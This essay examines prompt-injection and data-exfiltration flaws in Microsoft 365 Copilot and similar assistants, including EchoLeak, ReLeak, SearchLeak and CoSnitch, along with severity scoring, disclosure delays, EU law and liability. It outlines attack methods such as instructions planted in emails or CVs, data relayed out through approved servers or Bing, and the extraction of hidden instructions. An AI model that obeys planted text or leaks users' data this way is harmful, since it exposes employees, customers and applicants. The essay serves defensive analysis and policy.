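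The team that found EchoLeak has been less confident. Adir Gruss told Fortune (2025) that he would be terrified to deploy AI agents. After ReLeak, the team's researchers, by then at Cato, concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak, according to Infosecurity Magazine. They said an email could still be used to steal data through Copilot, and each new feature added more ways to send the data out. Cato sells security products and benefits from a harsh verdict. Still, Microsoft had learned from EchoLeak that a server on its approved list could forward stolen data. Attackers could later do the same through Bing, which a search for variants should have caught.

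### Is the harm small or hidden?

If attacks on office assistants are rare, the companies' decision to release early and repair later looks reasonable. Attacks may be rare because they take so much effort. Gruss's team needed about three months to work out how Copilot operated, as Fortune reports, whereas a phishing email takes minutes. But the effort required is falling, as Cato has since used AI agents to write and test its attacks.

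Customers could also miss an attack. Certera's *Critical Vulnerability in M365 Copilot* describes a flaw that the researcher Zack Korman found in July 2025, which let Copilot summarise sensitive files without leaving a trace in the audit log. Microsoft warns that attempts to reach sensitive information can go unnoticed without proper logging, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft details AI prompt abuse techniques targeting AI assistants*.

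David C advises organisations to log the model's full input and output where necessary, and to watch for failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts. A company that builds its own assistant can do this, but a Copilot customer depends largely on what Microsoft records and shares.

The lack of known victims is a fair reason to keep using assistants for ordinary work, but it does little to justify letting one read the plans for a secret merger, because a few careful thefts could have gone unnoticed.

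Some harm also happens without an attacker. Michael Bargury of Zenity said he had seen "many cases" in which agents revealed important information to employees who should not have had access, according to People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees*. He gave no number, and Zenity sells protection for AI agents, but he was describing exposures inside companies rather than researchers' demonstrations.

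### Broad access by default

Microsoft responds to such cases by saying that Copilot shows people only what they already have permission to see. Bargury replies that companies designed their permissions for humans, who are put off by a little inconvenience. An employee looking for the redundancy list gives up after a few folders, but an agent keeps searching.

Many companies know that their permissions are poorly managed. In a survey by CoreView, two-thirds of enterprises had delayed or cancelled Copilot, and 63 per cent had put off or limited reviews of who can open what because the reviews took too long. CoreView sells software for managing these permissions, and its two-thirds figure counts short delays together with cancellations. Even so, the survey suggests that many buyers were not ready to give Copilot access to everything their employees could open.

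Copilot's sales show that companies expect a benefit, but they don't measure one. They are even weaker evidence for broad access, because the alternative is an assistant that reads less, which would keep some of the benefit. Suppose an assistant is worth $1 million a year to a company and narrower access would preserve 90 per cent of that. If a serious leak would cost $10 million:

```
benefit lost through narrower access:   $1,000,000 * 0.10         = $100,000 a year
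extra risk that would cancel it out:    $100,000 / $10,000,000    = 1 percentage point a year
```

Broad access is worth having only if it adds less than one percentage point to the yearly chance of such a leak. These figures are invented, and no company has the data for reliable ones. Tests of FIDES suggest that tight restrictions can remove far more than 10 per cent of the benefit.

Given this uncertainty, narrow access is the better default. A purchasing department that needs Copilot to read suppliers' emails can turn that on, knowing the risk. If access is broad by default, a company that has never considered the risk takes it on anyway.

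### What Microsoft counts as a vulnerability

Microsoft announced a severity scale for flaws in AI systems in Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023). The current version, published by Microsoft, rates prompt injection by its effect:

| What the attacker can do | Severity |
|---|---|
| Steal another user's data or take privileged actions for them, without any user interaction | Critical |
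| Do the same with one or more clicks by the user | Important |
| Influence the assistant's output | None given |

Microsoft's severity ratings affect what researchers look for. Under the bounty rules Microsoft had published by December 2024, a Copilot flaw could earn a reward only if Microsoft rated it critical or important. Microsoft can investigate false or misleading content separately but does not give it a severity rating, so a researcher who got Copilot to give a false answer might earn nothing.

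Microsoft's scale also excludes some common reports, explicitly including the extraction of hidden instructions. According to TecnetOne, the engineer John Russell reported four problems in Copilot, including an injection that exposed its hidden instructions, and Microsoft replied that none of them was a vulnerability. Excluding the extraction of instructions is reasonable as long as they contain no secrets, because reading them does not give an attacker anyone's data.

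Microsoft's lack of a severity rating for altered output is harder to defend. In Bargury's 2024 demonstration, an email made Copilot give an employee the wrong bank details for a payment. That could cost a company more than the theft of an email's subject line, yet it appears to belong in the row with no severity. Microsoft is right that retrieved text should influence an answer, and it could not treat every biased product page as a security flaw. But it could add a rating for false output that people are likely to act on, such as payment details or security warnings.

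### One flaw, several ratings

A CVSS score combines eight grades. Four describe how hard the attack is: whether it works over a network, how complex it is, whether it needs an account, and whether the user must act. Three describe the loss of confidentiality, integrity (whether the attacker can alter data) and availability. The last, called scope, records whether the harm reaches beyond the flawed component. Experts can grade the same flaw differently. In NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation as of 05/22/2026* (2026), NIST and Microsoft agreed on seven grades for one flaw but disagreed on scope, because NIST thought the attack crossed a security boundary.

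Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) rates SearchLeak critical on Microsoft's own scale and 6.5, or medium, on CVSS. Expert Insights presented this as a disagreement between Varonis, which called SearchLeak critical, and Microsoft, which scored it 6.5. The critical rating is higher than Microsoft's scale would suggest, since SearchLeak needed a click. Microsoft treats the scale as a guideline and also considers how easy an attack is, but the record gives no reason for the rating.

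Press reports also disagree about the severity score the US National Vulnerability Database gives the Copilot flaw. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails, Files* (2026) lists the score as 7.5, while The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* lists it as 6.5.

CoSnitch also needed one click, but Microsoft scored it 8.8. The CVSS formula shows where the difference comes from:

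```

harm     ease     sum     score
SearchLeak                                3.595  + 2.835  = 6.430    6.5
CoSnitch, as Microsoft graded it          5.873  + 2.835  = 8.708    8.8
CoSnitch, with no loss of availability    5.177  + 2.835  = 8.012    8.1
```

Microsoft graded the loss of integrity and availability as high for CoSnitch and as none for SearchLeak. The integrity grade makes sense because CoSnitch could alter Copilot's memory. The availability grade, which accounts for 0.7 points of CoSnitch's score, is puzzling because Varonis describes no way to disable Copilot.

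CVSS also omits an attack's success rate. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* describes a medium-rated flaw in a programming assistant that worked on only some attempts. CVSS grades complexity only as low or high, so it can't distinguish an attack that works every second time from one that works once in 500 attempts. The base score doesn't include how many people use the product either.

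Companies mainly use these scores to decide which updates to install first, but a cloud assistant gives them nothing to install. Customers would rather know whether anyone used the flaw before the repair, which a severity score does not show. Exploit Intel's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* includes a separate assessment of SearchLeak by the US agency CISA, which found no exploitation and judged that attackers could not easily automate the attack. This assessment is more useful to customers, but it still depends on someone having looked for past attacks.

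### Repairs that customers cannot inspect

In its public record for SearchLeak, Microsoft describes the flaw in one sentence and says that it has fully fixed the flaw and customers need do nothing. It does not explain there how long the flaw existed or how it checked for earlier attacks. Customers get the repair quickly, but they cannot test it or work out how long they were exposed. They had even less information about ReLeak. When Infosecurity Magazine reported on it in December, two of its three flaws still had no published record, about three weeks after Microsoft had repaired them.

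Microsoft took about eight months to repair CoSnitch, although Fame Systems' *Cybersecurity & Protection* reports that the company quietly made a partial fix in February 2026. Researchers often give a company 90 days before they publish, so eight months is slow, especially for a flaw so similar to Reprompt. However, the attack required a click and has no known victims.

During those months, customers did not know they might want to disconnect Gmail from Copilot. Secrecy keeps criminals from copying an attack, but it also prevents customers from protecting themselves. For that reason, Måløy published his Word worm before Microsoft had fully fixed the flaw behind it. As a compromise, Microsoft could warn customers that a feature has an unfixed leak without describing how the leak works.

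Varonis recommends that companies treat Copilot like an employee with broad access to data, and review and monitor its activity. It does not advise them to stop using the assistant.

### What European law requires

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of finding out, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. They must also inform affected users. The Act's wider duties, such as secure design, apply from 11 December 2027.

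The Act covers a cloud service that a manufacturer designed as part of a product, if the product needs the service to perform one of its functions. Copilot in the installed version of Word seems to qualify. A chatbot that people use only through a website probably does not, though other EU rules on the security of cloud providers may apply.

Even where the Act applies, it requires a report only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious attacker has used the flaw, so an undetected theft does not have to be reported. Microsoft repaired all three ReLeak flaws after the reporting duty began, but the duty would not have applied because there were no known attacks.

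The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their behaviour or output. An amendment in July 2026 postponed this requirement to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A general office assistant is not high-risk in itself, but an employer who sets one up to rank job applicants could make it high-risk and take on the provider's duties. A CV with a hidden instruction, as in David C's example, would then be a legal problem for the employer as well as a security problem.

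Since August 2025, the AI Act has also required the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to protect those models. That duty mainly concerns threats such as theft of the model, and would do little about a leak like EchoLeak, in which the product sends out a customer's emails.

European data protection law applies more directly if a leak exposes personal data. The employer normally has to notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning about the leak, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A supplier that processes the data for the employer, as Microsoft does with Copilot, must tell the employer without undue delay. The employer depends on Microsoft for much of the evidence it needs to notify the regulator.

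David C refers developers to ETSI TS 104 223, a European technical standard on AI security, for the design of the assistant itself, but following it is voluntary.

### Who can prevent what

| Who | Can do | Cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Train the model to resist planted text and publish success rates after many attempts | Control the product's tools or the customer's permissions |
| Product maker | Close the ways out, limit tools, search its logs and repair the product for everyone | Guarantee that the model ignores planted text, or know which files a customer shared by mistake |
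| Employer | Correct permissions, remove unnecessary connections and keep the assistant away from some tasks | Inspect a repair or see all the assistant's traffic |
| User | Make specific requests and check recipients, links and figures | Notice a zero-click leak |

The product maker should bear most of the cost when data leaks through the product itself. It chose which servers the browser may contact and which tools can run without approval, and it can fix a leak for every customer at once. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI also make many of the models in their products, so they often have the model developer's responsibilities too.

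The employer should be responsible for files it shared too widely and for connections it added, because its suppliers control neither. Users should bear the least risk, because in ReLeak an employee could have done everything right and still lost data.

The table omits some of the people at risk. An employee's mailbox contains emails from customers, patients and job applicants, who never agreed to let an assistant read their messages and cannot change its settings. Neither Microsoft nor the employer bears all the harm when these people's data leaks, so both have too little reason to prevent it.

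Makers could object that liability for every successful injection would make them pay for crimes they cannot fully prevent, and would delay useful products. A narrower rule would answer most of that objection by making them liable only when data escaped by a method they already knew about from an earlier report, such as an approved server that forwards requests to an outside address. Under this rule, Microsoft would not have been liable for the Teams relay in EchoLeak, which was new to it, but would have been liable for any data that thieves later took through Bing by the same method.
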